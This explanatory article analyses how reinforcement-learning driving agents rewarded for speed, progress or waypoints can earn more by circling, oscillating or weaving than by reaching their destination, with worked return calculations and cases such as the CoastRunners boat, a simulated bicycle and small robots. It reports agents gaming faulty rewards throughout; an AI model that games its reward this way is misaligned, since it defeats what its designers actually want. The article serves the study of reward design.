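# Circling and oscillation in driving agents rewarded for speed or progress

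## What are speed and progress rewards, and what counts as circling or oscillation?

Circling and oscillation are two ways a self-driving program can score well without reaching its destination. They arise in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. If the reward rises with speed, or with movement towards a marker, a car that drives in loops or back and forth over one stretch of road may collect more reward than a car that drives to its destination and stops. Researchers call this "reward hacking" or "specification gaming". In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) object to both terms because they imply the program is at fault when it has correctly optimised a flawed reward, and they prefer to look for loopholes in the reward itself.

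### How a car learns from rewards

In a constructed example, a simulated car drives on a straight road that is 400 metres long and wide enough to turn round in. It starts at the zero mark and should reach a depot at the far end. Crashes in the simulator are harmless, and the car can repeat the trip thousands of times.

The learning program is the agent. Ten times a second it receives a description of the situation, the state, and picks an action. Designers decide what goes into each. In Asperti and Del Brutto's *MicroRacer* (2022), a small racing simulator for teaching, the state consists of 19 distances from the car to the edges of the track, fanned out over 60 degrees ahead, plus the car's speed. The action is a pair of numbers, one for acceleration and one for turning. Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *Driving Beyond Privilege*, work in CARLA, a simulator of town and country driving. Their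 agent sees an overhead image of the road and chooses among ten combinations of throttle and steering. (Strictly, partial views like these are "observations". OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL* keeps "state" for a complete description of the simulated world, while granting that the notation often blurs the two.)

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. Early in training it is close to random, and the car lurches off the road. After every action the simulator returns one number, the reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that choices which led to more reward become more likely. What the agent maximises is the return, the sum of rewards over the whole trip, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

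return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

*MicroRacer* uses γ = 0.99, so a reward ten seconds (100 steps) away counts for a little over a third of its full value.

An episode is one attempt at the trip, and it can end in two ways. Termination means that an event in the task ends it, such as the car reaching the depot or hitting a wall. Truncation means that a time limit outside the task ends it, say after 1,000 steps, with the car still on the road. The difference changes what the agent learns. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used programming interface for such simulators and explains why it keeps the two apart. After termination the agent can earn no more reward, so the algorithm sets the value of the future to zero. After truncation the algorithm uses an estimate of what the agent would have gone on to earn. The paper gives the example of a race over a fixed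 number of laps. If the last lap terminates the episode, the car may cross the line on a course that would put it into the barrier a moment later. If the last lap truncates the episode, the agent learns to drive as though the race went on. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also argues for using an estimate wherever the policy should keep working past the limit. A side effect is that when a car is circling for reward as time runs out, the algorithm counts estimated reward from laps the car never had time to drive.

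### Why designers do not simply reward arrival

The obvious reward for the example road, 1 at the depot and 0 everywhere else, is very hard to learn from. At 5 metres per second the trip takes 80 seconds, or 800 actions. An agent that starts out acting at random must complete the trip before it receives any reward, and even then it can't tell from the reward which of the 800 actions earned it. Knox and colleagues list this problem, known as credit assignment, among the challenges of designing rewards for driving, though they note that other tasks share it. They see it as one reason designers add rewards along the way. Discounting also weakens the signal. With γ = 0.99, the reward for an arrival 800 steps away is worth only about 0.0003 at the start line.

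Khanzada and Kwon compared an agent rewarded only for arrival with one rewarded at every step, using the same learning algorithm on lane-following routes with no other traffic. The arrival-only agent received 1 for ending the episode within two metres of the goal without a collision. It succeeded in 0% of episodes on the training routes and about 1% on new routes. The agent rewarded at every step succeeded in 69.5% and about 40%, respectively. The arrival-only agent hit something roughly 25 times per kilometre on the training routes, so it had almost no successes to learn from.

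That comparison does not isolate speed and progress, because the step-by-step reward also included penalties for drifting from the lane centre, crossing markings, colliding and stalling, and a bonus of 200 for arrival. Arrival-only rewards can also work with additional techniques. Khanzada and Kwon got 66% on the training routes by adding hindsight experience replay, which relabels failed trips as if the place the car reached had been the goal. They got 92%, better than the agent with the richer reward, by making the arrival-only agent's internal model of the road match that agent's model. But the second method still requires earlier training on step-by-step rewards, and hindsight replay achieved only about 1% on their overtaking task.

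Rewarding only arrival can also give the car no incentive to arrive quickly. An exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, describes a robot that gets a reward of 1 for escaping a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. The robot fails to improve, likely because every escape gives the same total reward, however long it takes.

Designers often reward the agent at every step for something that usually accompanies reaching the destination. The simplest choice is speed. In *MicroRacer*, Asperti and Del Brutto make it the only positive reward and penalise the agent for leaving the track or going too slowly. Since speed added up over time is distance, this in effect rewards the agent for metres driven. Other designers reward the change in position along the road. *Self driving algorithm for an active four wheel drive racecar* (2025)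 uses the distance gained along the track's centreline in the last time step, because a reward based on lap time alone would come too late. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a speed term to a centreline term. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) bases its progress reward on the straight-line distance to the goal. Designers can also place waypoints along the route and reward the agent for reaching each one. In *Shaped Policy Search for Evolutionary Strategies using Waypoints* (2021), a CARLA car receives a reward of 3.16 whenever it comes within half a metre of the next waypoint.

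Speed and progress rewards are usually combined with other reward terms. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) finds that collision penalties, speed control and deviation from the lane centre are among the most common terms in CARLA work.

In their chapter, Sutton and Barto argue that a reward should express what the designer wants and leave the method open. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces, for example, may learn to capture them while losing the game. Distance driven is a similar stand-in for reaching a destination. Yet they also mention, without objecting, that researchers have taught robots to walk by rewarding forward motion at each step. A stand-in becomes a problem when the agent can accumulate reward without achieving the intended goal.

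### Distance driven against net route progress

Suppose the car on the example road drives from the zero mark to 120 metres, turns round, goes back to 60 metres, turns again and stops at 100 metres. Not counting the turns, it has driven 120 + 60 + 40 = 220 metres. Its net route progress, the distance advanced along the intended route minus the distance lost, is 100 metres. A reward of one point per metre driven gives 220 points for this trip, while a reward of one point per metre of net progress gives 100.

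*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) identifies speed and distance, the usual stand-ins for progress, as a major problem because a car can earn rewards for them while moving away from its goal.

Three behaviours create the gap in different ways. *Circling* is driving in repeated closed loops without net progress along the route. *Oscillation* is moving back and forth over the same stretch, or repeatedly crossing the same waypoint. *Weaving* is moving from side to side while still advancing, which lengthens the path. The figures below are calculations for the example road and again exclude the turns at each end of the oscillation.

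| Behaviour | Path | Distance driven | Net route progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight drive | Start to depot | 400 m | 400 m |
| Circling | Ten laps of a circle of 6 m radius | 377 m | 0 m |
| Oscillation | Ten trips out and back over 20 m | 400 m | 0 m |
| Weaving | Start to depot, swinging 1 m to each side every 20 m | about 410 m | 400 m |

Weaving is milder than circling or oscillation because the car still reaches its destination and the width of the road limits how much extra distance it can add. A car that circles or oscillates can add distance without limit by repeating the same movement.

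### Reward farming and its look-alikes

All three names describe a car's path, not what caused it. A car may circle because circling increases its reward, which is reward farming, or for some more ordinary reason. To distinguish these cases, Knox and colleagues propose comparing the return of the trajectory the car drove with the return of the same trajectory, changed only enough to remove the odd behaviour. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole.

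An unstable steering controller can also make a car weave. In some CARLA projects, the policy sets only a target, such as a desired speed or a point to steer for, and a conventional controller turns that into pedal and wheel commands. If the controller is badly tuned, it steers back towards the lane centre too hard and repeatedly overshoots, whatever the reward. Under a reward for net progress, straightening the path loses no reward, so the weaving fails the test for farming. Under a reward for metres driven, the same weaving would earn about ten extra points over the length of the road. The test therefore shows whether the reward favours weaving, but the controller may still be the cause. Finding the cause requires changing the controller or the reward and seeing whether the weaving stops.

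A car can also orbit a waypoint because it cannot turn tightly enough. If the tightest circle it can drive has a radius of 6 metres and the waypoint lies exactly 6 metres to its left, a car with its wheel turned fully left will circle the waypoint without ever reaching it. From above, this looks like farming. But if the car is rewarded only for coming within half a metre of the waypoint, every lap earns zero, and it would earn more if it drove on, came back at a better angle and reached it. Where the permitted turning angle shrinks as speed rises, as in *MicroRacer*, slowing down may be enough to break the orbit.

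Undertrained policies also zigzag. Khanzada and Kwon's arrival-only agent crossed lane markings about 248 times per kilometre on the training routes, roughly ten times as often as the agent with the richer reward. It was rewarded only for arriving and never arrived, so it cannot have been zigzagging to collect reward. It had not learned to drive. More training may fix this kind of zigzagging, but it tends to entrench behaviour that earns reward.

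Some cases are hard to classify. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes highway cars that learned to change lanes to avoid crashes, then got stuck switching endlessly between two or three empty lanes. A constant reward for keeping to the rightmost lane helped steady them. The lane changes may have raised the return slightly, but it is at least as plausible that they had no effect on it, since training does not favour steadier driving when the return is the same.

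### Two meanings of "unbounded"

People sometimes blame this kind of looping on an "unbounded" reward, and the word covers two separate things.

Calling a reward unbounded can mean that the reward for a single step has no upper limit, as when the reward equals speed and the simulated car can go arbitrarily fast. Designers often set a limit. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models* divides speed by a maximum of 80 km/h, and *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* clips its progress reward to between −0.5 and 0.5 per step to keep training stable.

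It can also mean that the total has no ceiling, which is what matters for circling. The total can grow without limit even if the reward per step has a ceiling. A car that earns 0.5 points on every step collects 500 points in 1,000 steps and 5,000 in 10,000. Conversely, a reward of one point per metre of net progress limits the total without a ceiling per step. Doubling the car's speed doubles the reward per step and halves the number of steps, so the example road still yields 400 points from end to end.

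Time limits and discounting both limit the total reward. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that some tasks end only because of an artificial step limit, and that without it the return can rise further or become an infinite series. With discounting, the return is bounded whenever the reward per step is. Sutton and Barto's chapter shows that a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), so for γ = 0.99 the car can collect at most 100 points, however long it drives. This bound depends on γ, not on the length of the road. Every further lap still adds to the return, while reaching the depot ends the episode and stops the rewards, so the reward for arriving has to make up for all the laps the car gives up.

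## Why can driving in circles earn more than arriving?

Circling beats arriving when the reward contains a positive loop, the agent can repeat that loop, and repeating it brings a higher return than finishing the trip. A positive loop is a sequence of states that returns to its start with total reward above zero. If one lap takes k steps and its rewards, discounted back to the start of the lap, add up to L, then driving it for ever earns

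L + γᵏL + γ²ᵏL + … = L/(1 − γᵏ)

The car does better to keep circling if the return from circling exceeds what it would earn by driving on to its destination from the same spot. Without discounting, the return from circling is the reward per lap, L, times the number of laps that fit into the time left.

A bonus meant to speed up learning can create such a loop. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe an agent that moves along a row of states towards a goal worth 100 points, losing 1 point per step. The designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. Stepping forward and back then gains the agent 1 point, because the 3-point bonus outweighs the 2-point penalty for the two steps. With no discounting and no time limit, the agent eventually earns more this way than by reaching the goal.

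### A speed reward on a 1,000-metre road

In a hypothetical example, a car has to cover a 1,000-metre route. It drives at a steady 10 metres per second and chooses an action once a second. Each step at that speed earns 1 point, and the episode ends when the car arrives or after 1,000 steps. Driving straight to the destination takes 100 steps and earns 100 points, while circling until the time limit earns 1,000. Every lap is a positive loop because each step adds a point and no points are deducted.

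The same reward suits MicroRacer, where Asperti and Del Brutto want the car to go round a closed track as fast as possible, but it goes wrong when the task has a destination. *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in the extreme case, the best policy is to avoid every state that ends the episode, which gives an infinite return. This holds if every step gives a positive reward, later rewards are not discounted, and the agent is able to avoid all of those states.

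An experiment with a small Pac-Man game suggests that rewarding an agent for surviving can make it much less likely to win. In *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021) gave the agent 10 points for eating all the food and winning, took away 10 for losing, and gave 1 point per pellet. After 2,500 training games, it won 98.4% of its test games. An agent trained with an extra point for every step survived won 12.9%. It concentrated on dodging the ghost, which eventually caught it.

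### How large an arrival bonus is enough?

An obvious remedy is a bonus, B, for arriving. Without discounting, driving straight to the destination earns 100 + B and circling until the time limit earns 1,000, so B must exceed 900. The bonus needed grows with the time limit, and if there is no limit, no finite bonus is enough. Knox and colleagues list three CARLA projects that allow as much time as the trip would take at 10 km/h. On this road that is 360 seconds, so any bonus above 260 would be enough.

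Even a bonus above 900 only makes driving straight to the destination better than never arriving. A car that circles for 900 steps and then drives to the destination collects 1,000 + B, which is more than the direct drive earns for any B. To do this, the policy needs information about how much time is left.

Discounting can remove the reason to delay, because the bonus loses value while the car circles. Suppose there is no time limit and the bonus comes one step after the last speed reward. The two returns are:

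straight there: (1 − γ¹⁰⁰)/(1 − γ) + γ¹⁰⁰B

circling for ever: 1/(1 − γ)

The car that arrives and the car that circles earn the same reward for the first 100 steps. After that, the first receives the bonus B, while the second earns one point per step forever, which is worth 1/(1 − γ) at discount factor γ. Circling therefore leads by γ¹⁰⁰ × (1/(1 − γ) − B), and arriving earns more when B exceeds 1/(1 − γ). The length of the road affects the size of the lead but not this threshold.

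| Calculated for the 1,000 m road | Circling | Arriving, no bonus | B must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting, 1,000-step limit | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| γ = 0.99, no limit | 100 | 63 | 100 |
| γ = 0.999, no limit | 1,000 | 95 | 1,000 |

Yin and colleagues prove that the same threshold applies to any deterministic task with a constant positive reward r per step. The agent prefers shorter episodes when the value of ending is above r/(1 − γ) and longer ones when it is below. They recommend a low value for ending because they have in mind tasks such as balancing a pole, where the aim is to last longer, but a car with a destination needs a high one.

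The discount factor γ changes which behaviour is best here, although researchers often treat it only as a training setting to tune. An arrival bonus of 500 is more than enough to make arriving better than circling at γ = 0.99, but it is too small at γ = 0.999. Raising γ to make the car give more weight to distant rewards can therefore make circling the better choice again.

The length of a time step matters too. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, eight appear to use γ = 0.99, but their time steps range from 33 milliseconds to 2 seconds. At that γ, an endless stream of equal rewards has a discounted total of 100 times the reward for one step. That equals the undiscounted reward from about 3 seconds of driving with the shortest steps and 200 seconds with the longest.

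Shorter steps make the threshold easier to meet but the bonus harder to learn from. If the example car acts ten times a second and earns 0.1 points per step, the threshold at γ = 0.99 falls from 100 points to 10, but the destination is now 1,000 steps away. With a bonus of 20, the return from the start is about 10, and arriving is better than circling forever by only about 0.0004 points. That difference is probably too small for the car to learn reliably.

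A very large goal reward doesn't guarantee that arriving earns more than circling. *Reward Bound for Behavioral Guarantee of Model-based Planning Agents* (2024) criticises the habit of setting the goal reward to a number like 9999, because other states may have similarly large rewards. It gives a sufficient condition: the discounted goal reward must exceed the discounted total reward of every sequence of states that misses the goal. On the example road, a bonus of 9,999 is just too small at γ = 0.9999, because circling forever is worth 10,000.

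Designers can also subtract points for each time step. If each step loses 1.1 points and speed still earns 1, every lap loses points. But then ending the episode quickly reduces the loss, even by crashing, so crashing needs a large enough penalty of its own. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports both effects in agents that learn from demonstrations. The agents failed to complete their tasks when rewards were always positive, and were biased towards ending the episode when rewards were always negative. In the simpler environments, this bias alone was enough for them to learn to finish without any demonstrations.

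### Paying for approach but not charging for retreat

A progress reward looks safer than a speed reward, since a lap leaves the car no nearer its goal. The protection vanishes if the reward pays for getting closer and charges nothing for moving away:

reward = max(0, distance gained)

The 1998 bicycle experiment that Klassen quotes had this flaw.

Suppose the example car earns 1 point for every 10 metres it gains on its goal and loses nothing for moving away, so the straight drive still earns 100. On a circle of radius R, the car gets 2R closer to the goal during half of each lap and moves away during the other half. The whole lap is 2πR long, so the car earns reward for 2R/(2πR) = 1/π of the distance it drives, or about 32% of what straight driving earns per metre. This holds for a circle of any size and a goal at any distance, as long as the goal lies outside the circle.

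Without discounting, a car that circles for more than 1,000 × π metres (about 3,140 metres, or 314 steps) earns more than one that arrives. By the 1,000-step limit, the circling car has about 318 points, compared with 100 for the car that arrived.

With discounting and no time limit, circling forever earns (1/π)/(1 − γ), if the reward is treated as evenly spread over each lap. Driving straight to the destination earns (1 − γ¹⁰⁰)/(1 − γ). Circling therefore earns more when γ¹⁰⁰ is above 1 − 1/π, or about 0.68, which requires γ above about 0.996. At γ = 0.99 the car earns 32 points by circling and 63 by arriving, but at γ = 0.999 it earns 318 by circling and 95 by arriving.

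The 0.996 threshold gives less protection than it seems to, because it compares arriving only with circling from the start, and a car can also drive most of the way before it circles. At γ = 0.99, driving 900 metres and circling there forever earns about 72 points, more than the 63 for arriving. If arrival brings no bonus, then for any γ above about 0.68 some plan of this kind earns more than arriving, and lowering γ mostly moves the circling closer to the destination.

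Shuttling back and forth earns even more than circling if the car can reverse as fast as it drives forwards. Half of the distance it drives then counts as progress towards the goal, so the car earns reward at 50% of the straight-line rate, and after 2,000 metres it has earned more than it would by arriving. In practice, whether shuttling or circling earns more depends on how much time the car loses changing direction.

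A progress reward can also go wrong if it rewards the car at every step for progress it has already made. Suppose the car earns, at every step, the fraction of the route it has covered so far. Standing still partway along the route is then a positive loop. Arriving after 100 steps earns 50.5 points in total, while stopping 10 metres short and waiting there until step 1,000 earns about 941.

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ViStep-RL*, analyse the same mistake in agents that work through long visual tasks, such as finding a word in a series of images. They call a progress reward "loop-neutral" if it adds up to zero whenever the progress score returns to where it began. A reward equal to the current score at every step is not loop-neutral. They prove that it can give a higher total to an agent that stops just before the final answer than to one that advances steadily and finishes, and that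 the gap grows with the number of steps allowed. In their experiments, rewarding changes in the score instead of the score itself raised the completion rate by a modest 3.2 percentage points. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had already traced such faults to rewards that are not based on differences in a potential. Wiewiora (2003) notes that when rewards are based on such differences, no cycle brings a net benefit from the shaping.

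### Waypoints that pay more than once

If the example road has a waypoint every 100 metres, with the last one at the destination, and the car earns 10 points for each, the straight drive again earns 100 points. But if the car can collect the same waypoint repeatedly, it can cross the first one, drive 20 metres past it, turn round and cross it again. Ignoring the time spent turning, it crosses the waypoint every 4 steps, so by step 1,000 it has made 248 crossings and earned 2,480 points.

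With discounting, a bonus b collected every k steps is worth b/(1 − γᵏ), counted from the first crossing. At γ = 0.99, shuttling is worth about 254 points and driving on to the destination about 66. The designer would have to raise the destination reward from 10 points to about 473 to make driving on the better choice. For a car already at the 900-metre waypoint, 270 would be enough, but a car that earns more by shuttling at 100 metres never gets that far. The length of the road matters here, unlike under the speed reward, because shuttling earns more than driving on at every stage of the trip.

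*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a navigation agent that loops round one checkpoint to accumulate "infinite rewards", but looping can earn more than arriving even when its return is finite. Zhai and colleagues construct a small grid with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a waypoint worth 100 and a goal worth 10. The agent can collect the waypoint's reward at every step by pushing against a wall. This earns a discounted total of 1,000, so the best policy never goes to the goal.

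If an agent can collect each reward only once, it can't loop forever for more points, because the rewards run out, but it can still take a detour to collect them. Zhai and colleagues mostly study such "one-way" waypoints, which the agent can visit only once per episode. In a maze with locked doors, they gave the agent 2 points for each key picked up or door opened and 10 for reaching the goal. The trained agent took a 24-step route with more doors, although a 12-step route existed. When the goal was worth 1,000 points, the agent took close to 12 steps.

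Designers have used the same idea in navigation and instruction-following. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) describes an agent that moves between street-level panoramas and receives early rewards within 200 metres of its goal. Each panorama gives a reward only once, and only if the agent is getting closer, to stop the agent from repeatedly collecting rewards around the goal. A longer path can still earn slightly more than a short one. *ELLA* (2021), a method that rewards agents for completing subtasks of an instruction, caps the bonus for each subtask in an episode to stop agents from repeating subtasks for more reward.

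### Weaving for extra distance

Weaving needs no loop to pay. Suppose the car follows a sine wave that swings a distance a to each side of the straight line and repeats every λ metres. The path's slope at a point x metres along the road is (2πa/λ) × cos(2πx/λ). For gentle slopes, the extra length per metre of road is about half the square of the slope, and the square of a cosine averages one half. The path is therefore longer than the road by a factor of about

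1 + ½ × ½ × (2πa/λ)² = 1 + (πa/λ)²

An agent that swings 1 metre to each side with a wavelength of 20 metres drives a path 2.5% longer than a straight one. If it swings 2 metres to each side, the path is a little over 9% longer than the straight one.

On the 1,000-metre road, a reward of 1 point for every 10 metres driven until arrival therefore gives a weaving car about 102.5 points, compared with 100 for a car that drives straight. When the reward is for speed over a fixed time, weaving earns nothing extra. After 50 steps at 10 metres per second, both cars have earned 50 points, even though the weaving car is about 12 metres behind. Training then neither encourages nor discourages weaving, unless it slows the car down, in which case the car loses points.

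An arrival bonus B stops profitable weaving only if the return is discounted. Without discounting, the bonus is worth the same however late the car arrives, so weaving still earns the extra 2.5 points however large B is. With discounting, arriving later reduces the value of the bonus by more than the extra driving earns once B exceeds 1/(1 − γ), the same threshold as for circling.

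## Where has this behaviour been observed?

The clearest recorded cases of circling and oscillation for reward are a simulated bicycle from 1998, a boat in a video game from 2016 and a boat on a small grid from 2017. None of them is a car. Several small wheeled robots are physically closer to one, but in most of those cases either the reward or the behaviour differs from the loops in the calculations above. The older cases used learning algorithms that are now out of date, but they are still relevant because the fault lay in what the designers rewarded. A better algorithm would probably have found the same loops sooner.

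### A bicycle that circled near its start

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The agent learned with Sarsa, which estimates how much reward each action will lead to if the agent keeps following its current policy. According to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024), the goal was 1,000 metres from the start, and one neural network kept the bicycle balanced while another steered it.

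In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they attribute the circling to their reward function.

If the reward was proportional to progress towards the goal, one lap of a circle with a 50-metre radius earned as much as riding 100 metres straight towards the goal, so ten laps earned as much as the whole trip. With a 20-metre radius, it would have taken 25 laps.

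*Specification Gaming Examples*, a list of such failures that DeepMind researchers compiled, retells the case with the bicycle circling the goal instead of the start. The difference matters because a bicycle that keeps the goal at the centre of its circle never gets closer to it, so it would earn nothing from a reward for approach.

The same entry describes the loop as physically stable, so the agent may also have circled because a steady turn was easier to hold than a straight course. Cars don't fall over, so this cause would not apply to driving. In other respects the bicycle is the closest of the three older cases to the example car, since it steers towards a distant goal and is rewarded for progress. The circling occurred in Randløv and Alstrøm's early attempts, and their final agent learned to balance and reach the goal.

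### A boat that kept hitting the same targets

In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats round a course. They score points by hitting targets along the route but get no direct reward for advancing. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain that they had expected the score to reflect how well a player raced, so OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

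The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it still scored on average 20% higher than human players.

OpenAI states that the agent scored more than a boat can by completing the course in the normal way, so circling was the better policy if the score is the reward. This comparison is more useful than the 20% figure, which does not measure how much more circling scores than racing, because most people who play the game are trying to finish.

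The boat circled through three targets, probably because each took time to reappear. If it had shuttled over a single target, it would have had to wait for that target to return. The closest equivalent for a car is a waypoint that gives a reward more than once.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) treat the reward for hitting targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward that helps the agent learn, and conclude that it changed the best policy from racing to circling. OpenAI's account fits this description only loosely. The agent learned from the game's score, which did not directly reward progress round the course, so there was no obvious base reward for the targets to distort. To fix the circling by removing the points for targets, a designer would first have to write a reward for the race itself, because the agent would otherwise have little or nothing to learn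 from.

OpenAI did not report a corrected agent. Clark and Amodei suggest training the agent to imitate human players, who mostly try to finish, or asking people to rate its episodes. They think a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the circling. They also suggest training an agent on many other racing games so that it learns that finishing is usually the goal, but warn that it could generalise wrongly. If leaving the road carries only a small penalty in most games, the agent may treat it as unimportant in every game.

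### A boat race built to contain the fault

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a simplified version of the CoastRunners problem on a small grid. A boat moves one square at a time round a closed track, and an episode lasts 100 steps. The agent receives 3 points whenever it enters an arrow square in the direction of the arrow, which is clockwise, and loses 1 point per step. The researchers evaluate it by net route progress, calculated as clockwise minus anticlockwise motion round the track. This measure is not given to the agent.

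The agent can step back off an arrow square and on to it again for the whole episode. Each repetition takes two steps and gains 3 − 2 = 1 point, so the agent earns about 50 points per episode with no net laps. Leike and colleagues note that sailing round the track earns the same amount. An agent may therefore learn a loop even when it earns no more than the intended behaviour, because the reward doesn't favour either one and shuttling between two squares is probably easier to discover and learn than a full lap.

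Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps per run with 20 random seeds, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to collect high rewards but did badly on the hidden measure, because the boats "dither" instead of completing the race. The agents were good at earning the reward, so poor training can't explain the dithering the way it might explain a car's zigzagging early in learning.

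The researchers left the reward unchanged because they were looking for algorithms that could cope with a faulty one. They expected these two to fail, since neither has a mechanism for handling a faulty reward. They did identify the flaw, which is that the reward is not based on differences in a potential.

The boat race leaves out nearly everything about driving, including momentum, steering angles and other traffic. But it clearly shows that ordinary algorithms will oscillate over a waypoint that gives a reward on every crossing. It can't show how often designers choose such a reward by mistake, because Leike and colleagues chose it deliberately.

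*Specification Gaming Examples* also includes cases of oscillation outside driving. A soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to vibrate against it as fast as possible. A pinball agent learned to nudge the table so that the ball kept passing back and forth over a high-scoring switch.

### Small wheeled robots

The closest example to circling by a physical car is a small robot that a hobbyist trained to drive around an apartment. The robot had a camera and moved at a fixed speed of about 40 centimetres per second. The agent controlled only the steering, ten times a second. The hobbyist chose the soft actor-critic algorithm to train it because that algorithm needs relatively little driving data. When an accelerometer detected a collision, the robot backed up, turned round and carried on.

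A hobbyist's robot received zero reward for driving and a negative reward for hitting something. It first learned to drive in tight circles, which it could do forever given enough space. The hobbyist then added a small penalty that kept growing unless the robot drove straight, and limited how far the steering angle could change between camera frames. After that, the robot steered smoothly and generally drove straight for longer periods, but it still failed to avoid obstacles it had not seen before.

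This is a borderline case. The robot circled because of its reward, but each lap earned exactly zero, so it was not accumulating reward. Circling achieved the best possible return, as did any other way of avoiding all collisions. The robot also had no destination to neglect. The hobbyist had asked for the longest possible drive without a collision, and tight circles are a good way to achieve that. A reward made up only of penalties can also leave circling among the best policies for a car with a route.

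A Lego robot is a possible case of oscillation. *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, 2004) describes running Sarsa on board a small robot, which was given two learning tasks. *Specification Gaming Examples* has an entry, credited to Vamplew, about a robot that was rewarded for staying on a track and could turn left, turn right or move forward. It learned to reverse along a straight section by alternating left and right turns, instead of following the track round a curve.

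The robot had found a way to go backwards without a reverse action. Staying on the straight section presumably kept it from losing the track in the curve, and the reward did not depend on where along the track it was. Because the straight section has two ends, the robot would have had to drive forward again at some point to keep earning reward this way, which would make the behaviour oscillation. Vamplew's entry mentions only the reversing and gives no correction. The case still resembles driving in one respect, because many driving agents also earn reward for keeping to their lane.

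Another wheeled robot learned to reverse for a reason unrelated to looping. *Specification Gaming Examples* quotes a tweet by someone who connected a neural network to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, and rewarded speed while penalising hits on the bumper sensors. The Roomba learned to drive backwards because it has no bumpers at the back. This is an anecdote without data, and the loophole was in the sensors, since driving forwards would have earned the same speed reward.

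*Exploring the RL problem*, a tutorial for NVIDIA's robot-training software Isaac Lab, gives a better-documented example. It trains simulated Jetbots, small wheeled robots, to drive in a commanded direction. One version of the reward multiplies the robot's forward speed by its alignment, which is 1 when the robot faces the commanded direction and −1 when it faces the opposite way. When the commanded direction was behind them, the Jetbots learned to reverse, because their forward speed and alignment were then both negative and the product was positive.

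These Jetbots were still making progress in the commanded direction, and the tutorial acknowledges that reversing might be acceptable. Driving in circles earns no net reward here. If the wheels don't slip sideways, the reward, speed times alignment, is the robot's speed in the commanded direction, which adds up to zero over any closed loop as long as the command stays the same.

The correction removes that protection. To stop the reversing, the tutorial replaces the alignment a with eᵃ, which is always positive. The Jetbots then turned round and drove forwards in the commanded direction. But the new reward also pays a robot something for driving forwards the wrong way. By calculation, a steady circle earns about 1.27 times the robot's speed on average, and driving straight in the commanded direction earns about 2.72 times. Circling earns a little under half as much, so the reward still favoured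 driving straight. If a designer reused this reward for a trip that ends on arrival, every lap would add reward and circling could earn more than arriving.

Weaving can also occur in agents that aren't rewarded for speed or progress. *donkey rl simulation* (2018) describes experiments with a simulated Donkey Car, a small radio-controlled car for amateur self-driving projects. The throttle was constant, and the agent chose among 15 steering positions. It earned up to 1 point per step for staying close to the centre of the track, and the episode ended if it strayed too far. With camera images as input, it learned to drive well in about 100 episodes. The experimenter then processed the images to show only the lane lines, as at most two straight segments. Training took longer, and the car wriggled frequently, especially in turns.

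The experimenter attributes the wriggling to the loss of information about the background and the curvature of the lane. The reward supports this explanation, because at a fixed throttle the car could not earn more by driving a longer path, and every swing away from the centre reduced its reward. The wriggling was therefore a failure to maximise the reward, though it might look like the weaving described earlier, which increased reward.

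### Why published driving papers report no such loops

Research on self-driving cars contains few cases of this kind. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They included every such paper they had found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues when they began, plus several from venues that specialise in driving. They saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes, although they note that in reinforcement learning generally such loopholes often involve agents that drive or walk in loops.

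Their explanation is that designers probably remove the loops before publication. Eight of the research teams described their design process to Knox and colleagues, and all eight had roughly followed a cycle of training an agent, seeing it misbehave, and adjusting the terms of the reward or their weights until it drove satisfactorily. A car that circles instead of driving to its destination is easy to notice, so the behaviour would rarely remain at the end of this process.

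The cases above fit this explanation. Randløv and Alstrøm saw circles in their first experiments, and the hobbyist saw them in the first behaviour the robot learned. We know about the circles only because they wrote about their failed attempts. If they had described only the final reward and the final agent, as conference papers often do, we would not know that anything had gone wrong.

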